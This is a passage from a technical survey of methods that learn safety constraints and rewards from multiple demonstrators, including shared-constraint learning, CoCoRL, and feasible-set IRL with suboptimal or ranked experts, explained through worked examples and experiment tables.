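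*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) avoids this by learning only from safe demonstrations. Its method fits a model of how the system moves near the demonstrations, then uses the model to simulate small changes that would have earned the expert more reward. It treats these simulated runs as evidence of what is forbidden, since the expert could have done the same but didn't. On simulated robots, it produced safer policies from less data than existing methods that learn from fixed recordings. But if the assumed reward were wrong, the method would simulate the wrong improvements. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption of a known reward and looks for limits that experts with different goals have in common.

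## Drivers with different destinations who obey the same rules

An expert who stops a cart at position 0.2 may be obeying a rule or may like that spot, and more runs of the same task can't show which. Demonstrations from experts with different goals can help distinguish the two. Suppose that five drivers are heading for five different places, and none of them takes a road through a park that would shorten every trip. Suppose also that one driver in ten dislikes any given road for personal reasons, and that these dislikes are independent. The chance that all five drivers dislike the park road is then 1 in 100,000. Even if only one road in a thousand is closed to traffic, a ban is about a hundred times as likely as this coincidence.

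The argument is weaker if the drivers share a preference. If the park road is full of potholes, all five may avoid it even if no rule forbids it. Different destinations help distinguish a rule from a shared preference only if the shortcut is valuable enough to some driver to outweigh the potholes.

Most constraint learners can't use this kind of evidence. The survey by Liu and colleagues lists 18 lines of work on constraint inference, and only four handle more than one expert.

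### Why one task leads to too many prohibitions

The constraint-learning methods in the previous section compare the expert with a policy that earns more reward, then penalise whatever the policy does that the expert doesn't. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) explains how this fails when the learner's policy includes an entropy bonus. Such a policy gives every action some probability, so it sometimes visits places that the expert had no reason to visit. The constraint that best separates this policy from the expert forbids all of those places.

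This does little harm for the original task. Kim and colleagues prove that at least one of the constraints their single-task learner tries leads to a policy that earns at least as much as the expert. That policy's violation of the true constraint exceeds the expert's by an amount that shrinks towards zero with more rounds. Like Gaurav and colleagues' convergence theorem, this result guarantees behaviour, and the learned constraint can still be wrong. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, also work with a single task and known rewards. They look for a policy that balances caution against high-reward runs that may contain unsafe steps.

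One task can be enough if the designer narrows the possible constraints in advance. Kim and colleagues tested this on a simulated four-legged robot called the ant. One rule limited its speed to 0.75, and another kept it on one side of a sloping line. The learner received 20 runs and considered only constraints that were linear in the speed or the position. After ten rounds, its errors were 0.006 for the speed rule and 0.000 for the position rule. Kim and colleagues' adaptation of an earlier method by Glen Chou and colleagues had errors of 0.246 and 0.311. When they added noise to the expert's actions, the learner no longer found the exact constraint, but its policy was as safe as the noisy expert and earned more reward.

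### One constraint against several policies

Kim and colleagues' multi-task method assumes that every expert obeys the same constraint in the same environment, and that the learner knows the reward for each task. Costs range from −1 to 1, and a policy is safe if its expected total cost is at most zero. Like Gaurav and colleagues' ICL, the method alternates between finding the best policy under the current cost function and changing that function to raise the cost of the policies found so far relative to the expert's. Unlike ICL, it finds a policy for each task and adds up the cost differences over all the tasks. It considers only cost functions under which every expert is safe, and finally picks the one that does best on held-out data.

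Kim and colleagues describe this as a game in which one side chooses a constraint and the other chooses a policy for each task. Let J(π, f) be the total of f that policy π collects. With r_i for the reward in task i, π_i for the learner's policy and E_i for the expert's, the game is

max over c, min over all π_i, max over all λ_i ≥ 0 of Σ [J(E_i, r_i − λ_i c) − J(π_i, r_i − λ_i c)]

All tasks share the cost function c, but each has its own weight λ_i, which rises when that task's policy breaks the constraint.

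A small example shows why adding up the differences helps. Two drivers can each take the park road, the main road or a side road. The park road is the quickest for both, but it is closed. The first driver always takes the main road and the second always takes the side road. Before the learner infers any constraint, its policy for each driver uses the park road on 60% of trips, that driver's usual road on 30% and the remaining road on 10%. The table shows how much more or less often the learner uses each road than the driver does.

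| Road | First driver's task | Second driver's task | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Main | −0.7 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| Side | 0.1 | −0.7 | −0.6 |

The learner assigns a high penalty to each road with a positive number. From the first driver alone, it would forbid the park road and the side road, and from the second alone, the park road and the main road. When it adds the two drivers' numbers, it forbids only the park road. Learning a separate constraint from each driver and combining them afterwards works less well. If the learner forbids every road that either constraint forbids, it closes all three.

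### How many experts determine the constraint

The unknown constraint assigns a cost to each combination of state and action, so with n states and k actions the learner has nk unknown numbers. A policy's total cost is the sum of these costs, each multiplied by how often the policy takes that action in that state. An expert who uses the whole allowance has a total cost of exactly zero, which gives the learner one linear equation. An expert who could not earn more reward by breaking the rule might not use the whole allowance, and so gives the learner only an inequality.

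Kim and colleagues therefore require nk experts, or 400 for a grid with 100 cells and four moves. Each expert must be optimal and limited by the constraint, and their visit counts must be independent, so that no expert merely repeats what the others show.

Kim and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they say that the differences between these experts' visit counts determine the costs up to scale. All their runs have the same length, so adding the same number to every cost changes every expert's total equally. The learner therefore also needs to know that the limit is zero. Discounted problems have a further ambiguity. Potential shaping of the cost changes every policy's total by the same amount, so experts who start the same way in one environment can't reveal it, however many there are. As with rewards, this ambiguity matters only if the environment changes.

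Kim and colleagues consider exact recovery too strong a goal, because a learner needs the right costs only in places it has a reason to visit. They give a second guarantee for tasks drawn at random from some population. With enough tasks, the learner can plan for new tasks from the same population and, on average, come close to the experts in both reward and safety. Halving the allowed error takes four times as many tasks, while squaring the number of candidate constraints only about doubles the number of tasks needed. The guarantee covers only average performance, so the learner could still do badly on a rare task.

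The main experiment used far fewer tasks than the exact condition requires. The ant had to cross a maze to one of ten goals in the rightmost column, from one of two starting positions. It could walk through the walls, but each step inside one carried a penalty of 1. The learner knew the goals and had to infer the walls from demonstrations of all ten tasks. After one round, its policies matched the experts' in reward and safety, and after more rounds it approximately recovered the maze.

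A network trained on a single task inferred walls that didn't exist and would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training ten networks separately and taking the average or the maximum of their outputs also failed, as in the example with the roads. These results favour training on all the tasks together. However, the learner had help with movement, since it combined a route planner with controllers that could already walk in each of the four directions.

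### Constraints that depend on how the cart moves

Even ideal data may reveal something other than the rule. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, distinguish the states where a failure has already happened from those where it has become inevitable. The set containing both is called the backward reachable tube.

Suppose a cart must stay to the right of 0.2 and can accelerate by at most 1 in either direction. If it is at 0.3 and moving left at a speed of 1, it needs a distance of 1²/(2 × 1) = 0.5 to stop, so it will cross the line whatever the expert does. (This ignores the pole, which would make stopping harder.) A careful expert never gets into that state. The learner can't tell whether the rule forbids that state or only crossing the line, because experts behave identically under either rule. Qadri and colleagues prove this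 equivalence, and also that one round of exact constraint learning from a soft-optimal expert recovers the larger set, which includes the states from which a violation is unavoidable.

The learned constraint depends on the motor as well as on the rule. With a motor ten times as strong, the cart would stop within 0.05, and the learned constraint would forbid a safe state. With a weaker motor, the constraint would allow states from which the cart couldn't stop in time. Demonstrations of other tasks don't solve this problem if every expert uses the same cart.

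### Safe mixtures when the rewards are unknown

Someone watching traffic rarely knows where each driver is going or how much each one minds a detour. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) developed Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL), a method that doesn't need this information. It relies on the fact that any mixture of safe behaviours is safe.

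The method assumes that each cost is a weighted sum of known features. A policy's total cost is then φ·μ, where φ holds the unknown weights and μ the policy's feature expectations. Suppose that two drivers both respect a limit b, and that a policy copies the first on a share q of its trips and the second on the rest. Its total cost is

φ·(qμ₁ + (1 − q)μ₂) = q(φ·μ₁) + (1 − q)(φ·μ₂) ≤ b

This holds for every set of weights and for any number of limits at once, so any policy whose feature expectations are a mixture of the drivers' is safe. These mixtures form the convex hull of the drivers' feature expectations. In two dimensions, the hull is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

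For example, suppose the two features measure speeding and following too closely, and three drivers have feature expectations of (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1). Their convex hull is a triangle. A new policy at (0.3,0.3) lies inside it, because it equals 0.4 × (0,0) + 0.3 × (1,0) + 0.3 × (0,1), so CoCoRL certifies it as safe. A policy at (0.7,0.7) lies outside, because the two values can't add up to more than 1 in any mixture of the three drivers' policies, so CoCoRL does not certify it.

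That second policy may be safe. It is legal if the law limits each feature to 1, but not if the law limits their sum to 1. The three drivers would obey the law in both cases. Lindner and colleagues prove that, for this reason, no set larger than the convex hull is certain to be safe.

To plan for a new reward, the learner uses the sides of the hull as constraints. For the triangle, neither feature may be negative and their sum may not exceed 1. A standard constrained reinforcement learning algorithm can then find the best policy that satisfies these constraints.

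### The safety and convergence theorems

The safety theorem is that every policy in the hull satisfies all the true constraints. The demonstrators must be safe, but they needn't be optimal, and their rewards can take any form. The proof doesn't use the environment's transitions, so the learned limits still apply if the car handles differently, as long as the learner computes the policy's feature expectations for the new car.

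When the learner estimates the averages from recorded runs instead of knowing them exactly, a certified policy can slightly exceed a limit. Halving the permitted excess takes about four times as many runs per driver. For stricter safety, the learner can keep only the points that lie in the hull for every plausible value of the averages, but with few runs there may be no such points.

The convergence theorem does assume that each demonstrator is optimal, that their rewards are weighted sums of the features, and that new rewards come from the same population. An optimal driver's features then lie at a corner of the true safe set, apart from ties. If the law limits each feature to 1, the true safe set is a square, and a driver who enjoys both speeding and tailgating would choose (1,1). Once the learner has seen such a driver, the hull grows to the full square and CoCoRL certifies the policy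 at (0.7,0.7).

Lindner and colleagues calculate how many demonstrations are enough. For a safe set with four corners, 349 demonstrations leave at most a 5% chance that a new task has a better safe policy outside the hull than inside it. They give a similar formula for approximately optimal drivers, but the number it produces can be too large to be useful in practice. For two features, γ = 0.9 and moderately reliable drivers (β = 1), it is about two billion demonstrations.

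Optimal demonstrators can also show that some policies are unsafe. Suppose speeding is the only feature, and one driver has a total of 0 and another has 0.2. If the second driver isn't indifferent between these totals, that driver must like speeding, and would have chosen 0.3 if it were allowed. The learner can therefore rule out every total above 0.2. With two or more features, there are often policies that the learner can neither certify nor rule out, such as the one at (0.7,0.7).

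### CoCoRL on grids and at an intersection

Lindner and colleagues first tested CoCoRL on ten-by-ten grids with 20 goal cells and ten cells that the agent could visit only a limited number of times. They averaged the results over 100 random seeds. CoCoRL always returned safe policies, which approached the best safe policy as the number of demonstrations grew. None of three methods based on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) learned safe policies, although one was given the experts' rewards and had to learn only a shared penalty.

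Another baseline stored the experts' policies and chose the best one for each new reward. It did exactly as well as CoCoRL, even with new goals. But when actions in the grid no longer had random effects, the baseline produced unsafe policies, while CoCoRL remained safe.

The second test simulated a four-way intersection where drivers wanted to turn left, turn right or go straight, and had different preferences about speed and steering. The constraints limited how often a car could exceed the speed limit, get too close to another car, collide or leave the road. CoCoRL stayed within these limits in every setting and needed about 200 demonstrations to achieve a high reward. The IRL policies usually avoided crashes but broke the speed limit and followed too closely. They did worse on new tasks, probably because the size of the learned penalty no longer suited the reward.

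In this experiment, a policy could count as safe even if it collided on up to 5% of steps. When CoCoRL's search found no policy inside the hull, the car fell back on stopping before the intersection, which was safe but earned no reward.

### Whether a shared penalty can explain two drivers

Lindner and colleagues also prove that ordinary IRL can be unsafe when experts obey constraints. In a simplified version of their example, two roads lead to a station, and a driver may use each for at most half of all trips, so the only legal behaviour is to use both equally. A reward that makes this optimal must value both roads the same, but then always taking the first road is also optimal, even though it's illegal. A learner with an entropy bonus would split its trips evenly here, but not if a new reward favoured one road.

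The second proof concerns a penalty that two drivers share. The first driver likes both roads equally, and the second driver gets 1 more reward from the second road. Both obey the law and split their trips evenly between the roads. The penalty must be the same on both roads for the first driver, but 1 higher on the second road for the second driver. No single penalty can meet both conditions, even though the learner knows both rewards.

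Kim and colleagues reply that this result doesn't apply to their method, because the method scales the learned cost differently for each task. Scaling works for these two drivers. If the learned cost is 0 for the first road and 1 for the second, a weight of 0 for the first driver and 1 for the second makes both drivers indifferent between the roads, so an even split is optimal for each.

But the reply doesn't cover every case. Suppose a third driver gets 1 more from the first road than from the second, and must also split trips evenly. No positive weight on the existing cost can explain this split, because penalising the second road only makes the first more attractive. The learner needs another cost for the first road. The law contains two limits, but Kim and colleagues' method, as they describe it, learns one cost function. Extending it to learn several would fix this. CoCoRL can already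 represent any number of limits.

Kim and colleagues also criticise CoCoRL for keeping the learner within the experts' demonstrated behaviour, which they say could make the learner extremely suboptimal on new tasks. How serious this is depends on the features. In the grids, the features were how often an expert took each action in each cell, so a mixture could only replay what the experts had done, which is why storing the experts' policies worked equally well there.

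After learning from drivers who turned left or right at the intersection, CoCoRL drove straight ahead safely. The hull didn't limit the direction of travel because Lindner and colleagues inferred the constraints using only the four features that the law restricted. This is good evidence that CoCoRL can handle new tasks when someone knows which features matter for safety. If direction had been a feature, the learner would have needed demonstrations of driving straight.

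The two groups didn't test each other's methods. Kim and colleagues' method seems better when the rewards are known and the experts left much of the environment unexplored. CoCoRL is the safer choice when the rewards are unknown and a short list of features captures everything that could be dangerous.

### Unlabelled runs with shared or different rules

CoCoRL doesn't need each driver's goal as input, but it works best with several runs from the same driver, because it has to estimate average behaviour. Shah and colleagues use shuffled, unlabelled runs. Their method groups the runs by intention with expectation-maximisation, fits a reward to each group, and looks for forbidden states that all the groups share. It considers only states that no expert visited, and adds the one to the forbidden set that, when forbidden, makes the recorded runs most likely.

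Forbidding an unvisited state never makes the recorded runs less likely. If, under the current model, 20% of runs would cross a cell that nobody visited, forbidding the cell makes each recorded run 1.25 times as likely, and a set of 20 runs about 87 times as likely. The method therefore stops adding constraints when the improvement in likelihood falls below a chosen threshold. Fitting different goals helps because when a reward already explains why someone avoided a cell, forbidding that cell improves the likelihood less.

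Shah and colleagues tested this on a six-by-six grid with ten runs from an expert who liked grass and ten from one who liked rocks. The method correctly marked the water cells as forbidden, but even with two goals it still made the single-task error of marking several ordinary cells as forbidden because neither expert had visited them.

Drivers may also obey different rules. In *Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues give the example of trucks, which should keep a different distance from the vehicle ahead than cars do. Suppose cars must stay at least 30 metres back and trucks 50. A learner that looks for one shared rule observes cars legally following at 30 metres and may conclude that trucks can too. CoCoRL would make the same mistake, because its safety theorem assumes that every demonstrator obeys the same limits.

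Qiao and colleagues' method repeats three steps until its policies reproduce the experts' runs. First, it estimates how often each type of driver takes each action in each state, and assigns every run to the type that fits it best. Next, it learns a separate constraint for each type from the runs in that group. Finally, it trains a policy for each type under that type's constraint, encouraging the policy to resemble the type's most distinctive behaviour and not that of the other types.

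The first step uses whole runs because a truck and a car may behave identically for long stretches. Its theoretical basis is that different policies can't have the same long-run frequencies of states and actions. Qiao and colleagues report that their method recovers constraints and controls agents better than competing methods, both on grids and with simulated robots. But the demonstrations in some of the robot tests should be easy to sort, since one type of expert had to stay on the left of the starting area and the other on the right.

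Even perfect sorting of the runs would not show that the groups follow different rules, because Qiao and colleagues assume that the groups differ in their constraints. Shah and colleagues assume instead that the groups share their constraints and differ in their rewards. The same two groups of runs could fit either assumption, so the learner needs outside knowledge, such as the traffic code, to choose between them.

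### Using learned constraints in controllers

In robotics, researchers can design the demonstrations to make these explanations easier to separate. *DEMONSTRATE* (2025) describes a system that learns from several robot tasks and then carries out new ones from plain-language instructions. It assumes that the tasks' costs and constraints have the same mathematical form and differ only in their parameters. For each task, the demonstrator provides equal numbers of runs in which the unsafe region affects the best path and runs in which it doesn't. A learner can estimate the goal from the unaffected runs, then attribute the detours in the others to the constraint.

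*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) uses a variant of Kim and colleagues' method to build a safety filter. The filter lets an existing controller act until its next action would lead to danger, then substitutes the closest safe action. To do this, it must identify states from which failure is inevitable. The dependence on the cart's motion that Qadri and colleagues identified is therefore an advantage here, as long as the machine stays the same.

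The learner infers the constraint by comparing the existing controller with an expert who follows that controller except where doing so would be unsafe. It then uses the constraint to label simulated states as safe or unsafe, and trains the filter on those labels. The table compares this filter with one trained on the correct labels.

| Task | Collisions, learned labels | Success, learned labels | Collisions, correct labels | Success, correct labels |
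|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot avoiding an obstacle | 0.0% | 80.6% | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0.6% | 99.4% |
| Car avoiding an obstacle | 1.8% | 97.6% | 0.3% | 99.6% |
| Quadrotor avoiding the ground | 17.1% | 77.2% | 1.5% | 98.0% |

In the pendulum task, which resembles cart-pole without the cart, learning the constraint had no measurable downside. The point robot had a different starting position and destination on each of its 150 training runs, but all the runs passed near the obstacle. The learner found the obstacle and also marked distant regions as forbidden because the expert had never been there. Varied destinations prevent false prohibitions only in the areas the runs cover.

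The quadrotor performed much worse with learned labels, although two competing methods collided in at least 65% of runs. Part of the problem was a shortcut that Yang and Sibai used to speed up training. Without it, the collision rate fell to 9.3% and the success rate rose to 87.6%. They also explain how to train one filter on several tasks with different controllers, but report no experiment that does so.

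## Experts of unequal skill

Two people with the same goal can behave differently because one is less skilled. Someone who lets the cart drift away from the target may be trying to reach it but lack the skill, or may be skilled and only trying to balance. A learner should discount the drift as an error in the first case, but in the second, the drift is evidence of what the person wants.

The pattern of a soft-optimal expert's choices can help distinguish lower skill from a different goal. Suppose three actions earn rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and have no later consequences. An expert with λ = 1 chooses them with probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and a less skilled expert with λ = 4 does so with probabilities 0.42, 0.33 and 0.25. Both experts rank the actions in the same order, and for both, the log-odds of the first action over the third are twice those of the second over the third. A different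 goal would usually break this pattern.

Real mistakes are often not purely random. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2024) models each demonstrator with their own level of randomness and their own bias in the reward, and estimates both without being told who is skilled. But the same bias could describe a demonstrator who misjudges the shared goal or one who has a different goal. In this respect, it is much like the personal rewards of teachers with different styles.

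### A declared limit for each demonstrator

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes each demonstrator k by a number ε_k, an upper limit on how far that demonstrator falls short of the best possible behaviour. (This is a different Kim from the one behind the shared-constraint method.) The method doesn't model the demonstrators' mistakes, and none of them has to be optimal.

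Let d_k(s,a) be the share of demonstrator k's discounted time spent taking action a in state s. The demonstrator's average reward is then r·d_k, and the shortfall under a candidate reward r is

shortfall(r, d_k) = max over d of r·d − r·d_k

where d ranges over the shares that any policy can produce. The learner keeps r if every demonstrator's shortfall is at most the declared limit. Since doubling r would double every shortfall, the method considers only non-negative rewards that add up to 1 over all states and actions.

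Each limit amounts to a linear condition. The learner looks for numbers v(s), one per state, such that

v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γE[v(s')] for every state and action

(1 − γ)v̄ − r·d_k ≤ ε_k for every demonstrator

Here v̄ is the average of v over the starting states. The first line makes v at least as large as the best achievable values, and the smallest such v equals those values. The second line therefore has a solution exactly when each demonstrator is within the limit. Each new demonstrator adds one inequality, and the feasible reward set is the intersection of the sets for the individual demonstrators.

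### Two demonstrators and three actions

Suppose the cart problem has one state and three actions: hold the cart on the left (action 1), hold it on the right (action 2), or drop the pole (action 3). Anna always chooses action 1 and Ben always chooses action 2. Someone declares that each expert's average reward is within 0.1 of optimal. With one state, the best average reward is the largest of the three actions' rewards, so each expert's shortfall is easy to compute.

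| Reward for actions 1, 2 and 3 | Anna's shortfall | Ben's shortfall | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.52, 0.48, 0) | 0 | 0.04 | Kept |
| (½, ½, 0) | 0 | 0 | Kept |
| (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | 0 | 0 | Kept |
| (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) | 0.1 | 0.1 | Kept |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | Excluded |
| (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | Excluded |

If both people have the reward in the first row, the limits are true and Ben is slightly less skilled. But suppose Anna values only action 1, so her reward is (1, 0, 0). The learner excludes this reward because Ben would do very poorly under it. It may then plan with (½, ½, 0) and hold the cart on the right, which earns Anna no reward. The result is a compromise, as it was when the learner pooled the balancer and the target-seeker.

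The method does not detect when experts' goals conflict, because some reward is always feasible. The uninformative reward (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) makes every policy optimal, so it satisfies any limits. Even if both limits were zero, (½, ½, 0) would also remain in the set. The equations for two soft-optimal experts with different horizons are more helpful here because they may have no solution if the experts' goals differ.

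Kim and colleagues state that the declared limits must hold under every reward in the set that the learner is trying to recover, an assumption that fails in this example. Ben's true limit under Anna's goal is 1. Declaring that limit would keep her reward from being excluded but make Ben's demonstrations useless, because a limit of 1 excludes no rewards. Someone therefore has to know how well Ben serves Anna's goal before the learner has inferred that goal.

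The method can expose the conflict by adding a condition that one demonstrator beats another by a known margin. For example, if Anna said her behaviour was at least 0.2 better than Ben's, no reward would satisfy both that condition and Ben's limit of 0.1.

### When another demonstrator shrinks the set

Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set. It shrinks the set exactly when at least one reward in it gives the new demonstrator a shortfall above their limit. With only Anna's data, the reward (1, 0, 0) remains. It gives Ben a shortfall of 1, which exceeds his limit of 0.1, so adding him shrinks the set. A third person who always chose action 1, as Anna did, and had the same limit as her would remove nothing.

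Kim and colleagues also give a simpler sufficient condition. If the earlier demonstrators used N combinations of state and action, and the newcomer spends a share α of the time on other combinations, then any limit below α/N shrinks the set. For α = 0.2 and N = 100, any limit below 0.002 is enough. This threshold is small because the rewards add up to 1 over all combinations, which makes the average reward small as well.

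The proof uses a reward that assigns 1/N to each combination already used and zero to all others. Under this reward, the earlier demonstrators are optimal and the newcomer falls short of optimal by α/N. In the example, when Ben joins Anna, this reward is (1, 0, 0), which is Anna's true reward. A smaller set therefore indicates progress only if the limits are true.

### Two guarantees of recovery

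When the limits are true, Kim and colleagues measure the remaining error as the largest shortfall of the truly optimal behaviour, d*, under any reward still in the set. They call this the gap.

One guarantee applies when the demonstrators, or some mixture of them, come close to optimal behaviour. If the mixture has shares d and an average limit of ε, then

gap ≤ Σ|d − d*| + ε

For example, if the differences in shares add up to 0.06 and the average limit is 0.02, the gap is at most 0.08.

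The other guarantee doesn't need anyone to be nearly optimal. Let r̃ be a wrong reward, under which d* falls short by more than δ, and let r' be a reward for which d* is optimal. Then

shortfall(r̃, d_k) = shortfall(r̃, d*) + (r̃ − r')·(d* − d_k) + shortfall(r', d_k)

The middle term is positive if moving from r' to r̃ helps the optimal policy more than it helps demonstrator k. Suppose it is positive, δ is 0.05, demonstrator k's limit is 0.20, and k's shortfall under r' is 0.16. If d* falls short by 0.06 under r̃, then k must fall short by more than 0.22, which exceeds k's limit and so excludes r̃. If the demonstrators' limits exclude every r̃ under which d* falls short by more than δ, the gap is at most δ.

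This shows how several people with different weaknesses can reveal a goal that none of them achieves. The limits must be tight as well as true, because a limit of 0.4 would not have excluded r̃ by this argument. A user can't check the condition on real data because it refers to the optimal policy, which nobody has observed.

The uninformative reward always has a gap of zero, so a zero gap alone doesn't establish what the learner should do. Kim and colleagues therefore choose the reward that most separates the demonstrators' average behaviour from a baseline policy assumed to be much worse, such as acting at random. This serves the same purpose as the reward centroids described earlier. For Anna and Ben, the chosen reward gives nothing for dropping the pole and is divided about equally between left and right.

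### How maximum-entropy and ranking methods can stay wrong

Maximum-entropy methods look for the reward that makes all the demonstrations together most likely, so many poor demonstrators can outweigh a good one. Suppose one careful person picks the better of two actions 95% of the time, with a limit of 0.05 on how far their expected reward falls short of the best possible. Three others, with a limit of 1, always pick the worse action. The feasible set allows the worse action to be worth at most 0.053 more than the better one, and the three poor demonstrators don't change this bound. A maximum-entropy learner with λ = 1 for everyone assigns all the reward to the worse action.

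Telling the learner which demonstrators are less skilled only raises the number of poor demonstrators needed to mislead it. With λ = 10 for the poor demonstrators, 15 of them have the same effect as three did before. Kim and colleagues prove that for any fixed settings of this kind, enough poor demonstrators will mislead the learner, even when the paper's first guarantee makes the gap as small as desired.

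Ranking methods instead use the demonstrators' order of skill. T-REX fits a reward so that better demonstrations probably get higher totals. In Kim and colleagues' counterexample, the best demonstrator always takes action 1, two mediocre ones nearly always take action 2, and the worst always takes action 3. The training data consist of three correct comparisons, each ranking one of the other demonstrators above the worst. If the mediocre demonstrators take action 2 at least 95% of the time, the fitted reward is 1 for action 2 and 0 for actions 1 and 3, because the better demonstrator mostly takes action 2 in two of the three comparisons.

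This counterexample is weaker than it looks because it leaves out the comparisons between the best demonstrator and the mediocre ones, which a complete ranking would include. Adding them moves the whole reward to action 1. Ranking has a more basic problem when demonstrators are equally good at different parts of a task, because then there is no order to learn from.

### Portals and arithmetic tools

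Kim and colleagues tested this last situation on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that move the agent to another square. In one version, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the one before, so the twentieth was optimal. In the other, each demonstrator knew only one portal, which no other demonstrator knew. Every demonstrator gave 100 runs of up to 40 steps, and all of them, including the optimal one, had a limit of 0.1. The table shows the optimal policy's shortfall under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

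| Demonstrators' knowledge | Number of demonstrators | Feasible-set method | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing | 1 | 0.428 | 0.594 |
| Growing | 20 | 0.002 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | 1 | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| One portal each | 20 | 0.043 | 0.550 |

When each demonstrator knew only one portal, adding demonstrators hardly helped the maximum-entropy learner, which kept fitting the detours that most of them took, while the feasible-set method improved almost tenfold. This is good evidence that the feasible-set method can combine partial skills, at least when everyone has the same destination.

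The second test used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to score answers to arithmetic questions. A correct answer listed one to five calls to tools for adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and raising to a power. Each of five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. After training on 2,000 questions, the model compared correct answers to 200 new questions with answers that could contain one wrong tool name.

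The feasible-set method chose the correct answer 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with five. It averaged 70.2% across all numbers of demonstrators, compared with 32.3% for maximum entropy, which is below the 50% expected by chance.

Some of that advantage probably came from the baseline. The feasible-set method also received answers in which every tool was "unknown", which is what the demonstrators wrote when they didn't know a tool. Distinguishing the demonstrators from this baseline therefore directly identifies their correct calls. The test measured only how the model scored finished answers, and Kim and colleagues did not use the learned scores to train a model to write answers.

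When the true limits are unknown, one suggestion is to start with loose limits and tighten them while monitoring validation performance and violations of the conditions. This would not have helped with Anna and Ben, whose limits can be tightened to zero without violating any condition.

### One optimal expert among weaker ones

The idea of using declared limits is older. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) considers a learner that has one optimal expert and weaker ones with known limits. Its example is a racing team that can record professionals, test drivers and promising young drivers.

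The optimal expert's behaviour alone allows any reward of the form

r(s,a) = V(s) − γE[V(s')] − ζ(s,a)

where ζ is zero for the actions the expert takes and can be any non-negative number for the others. It measures how bad each rejected action is. If a weaker expert takes some of those actions and still loses at most ξ in total, the discounted sum of ζ along that expert's runs can't exceed ξ. For experts who never act randomly, this caps ζ at ξ for every rejected action that the weaker expert takes.

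For example, suppose the professional brakes late at a corner and the amateur brakes early. The professional's behaviour shows only that braking early is no better. If we also know that the amateur's total reward from that corner onwards is at most 0.5 below the professional's, then braking early reduces the reward by at most 0.5. An amateur who drove exactly like the professional would add no information, and neither would one whose reward could be far below the professional's. The most informative weaker expert therefore behaves very differently from the professional but earns almost as much reward.

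The limits restrict only ζ and leave V free, so potential shaping remains possible however many weaker experts the learner observes. Poiani and colleagues prove that estimating the smaller set takes at least as much data as the single-expert problem, and can take more when the weaker experts act randomly. Sampling every state and action equally often is close to the best strategy when the limits are small enough.

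An optimal expert doesn't protect against mistaken goals. If Anna is the optimal expert and Ben has a limit of 0.1, the learner still excludes (1, 0, 0). It can now rule out rewards that favour Ben's action, but it must conclude that his action is almost as good as hers.

### Taxi drivers in order of success

Ranking experts requires less knowledge than setting numerical limits. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts* (Castro, Li and Zhang, 2019) uses a ranking to learn what good experts avoid. Suppose an expert always takes action a, which earns 1, while b earns 0 and c loses 1,000. The learner can't tell b and c apart from this expert's behaviour alone, but it can if it also sees a mediocre demonstrator take b and a poor one take c, and knows which of them does better.

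One method looks for reward weights w that give every demonstrator in a higher rank a larger w·μ than those in lower ranks, where μ is the demonstrator's feature expectations. It makes the gaps between ranks as large as possible but allows some demonstrators to fall on the wrong side of a gap, subject to a penalty. Unlike most inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods, it never has to plan with a candidate reward.

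On a 16-by-16 grid, even rows were better than odd ones, but the optimal route didn't show this. From the demonstrations of four ranks of demonstrators, the method learned to prefer the even rows, and its policies performed at least 20% better than those from Abbeel and Ng's method. Abbeel and Ng's method used only the expert's demonstrations, so the comparison shows the value of the extra demonstrators more than the quality of the algorithm.

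Castro and colleagues then used GPS records from taxis in Hangzhou, China. From a year of data on 5,000 taxis, they took the weekdays of one month and ranked drivers by the share of the day each driver spent without a passenger. Ten drivers from each of three ranks provided the demonstrations, on a map with 2,203 road segments. The learned reward led to high values near the airport, bus stations and hospitals, and low values on mountain roads. The city centre also had a fairly low value, which agrees with earlier findings that successful drivers often avoid its traffic.

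These results are plausible, but nobody tested whether the advice helped drivers find passengers. Castro wrote the paper in 2011, and when posting it eight years later he said he would not submit it for review in that form. The ranking also treats all drivers as having the same goal. A driver who takes long breaks near home may be pursuing a different goal well, but the ranking counts the breaks as poor skill and may lead the learner to mark the roads near that driver's home as bad places to find passengers.

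### Cart-pole experts who each know part of the track

An expert can also be skilled in some states and not in others. In *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023) trained a cart-pole policy that reached the maximum score of 500 and kept the cart within 2 units of the centre. They divided the distance from the centre into one, two, three or five bands and created an expert for each. Each expert copied the trained policy inside its own band and pushed at random everywhere else. With two or more bands, no expert could balance the pole alone, but together the experts covered everything the trained policy could do.

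The learner acts by itself instead of learning from recordings. When its own estimates are too uncertain, it queries the experts for the action they would take. It fits a separate model to each expert and follows the expert with the clearest preference in the current state. An expert outside its band pushes left and right equally often, so its preference is close to zero and the learner doesn't follow it.

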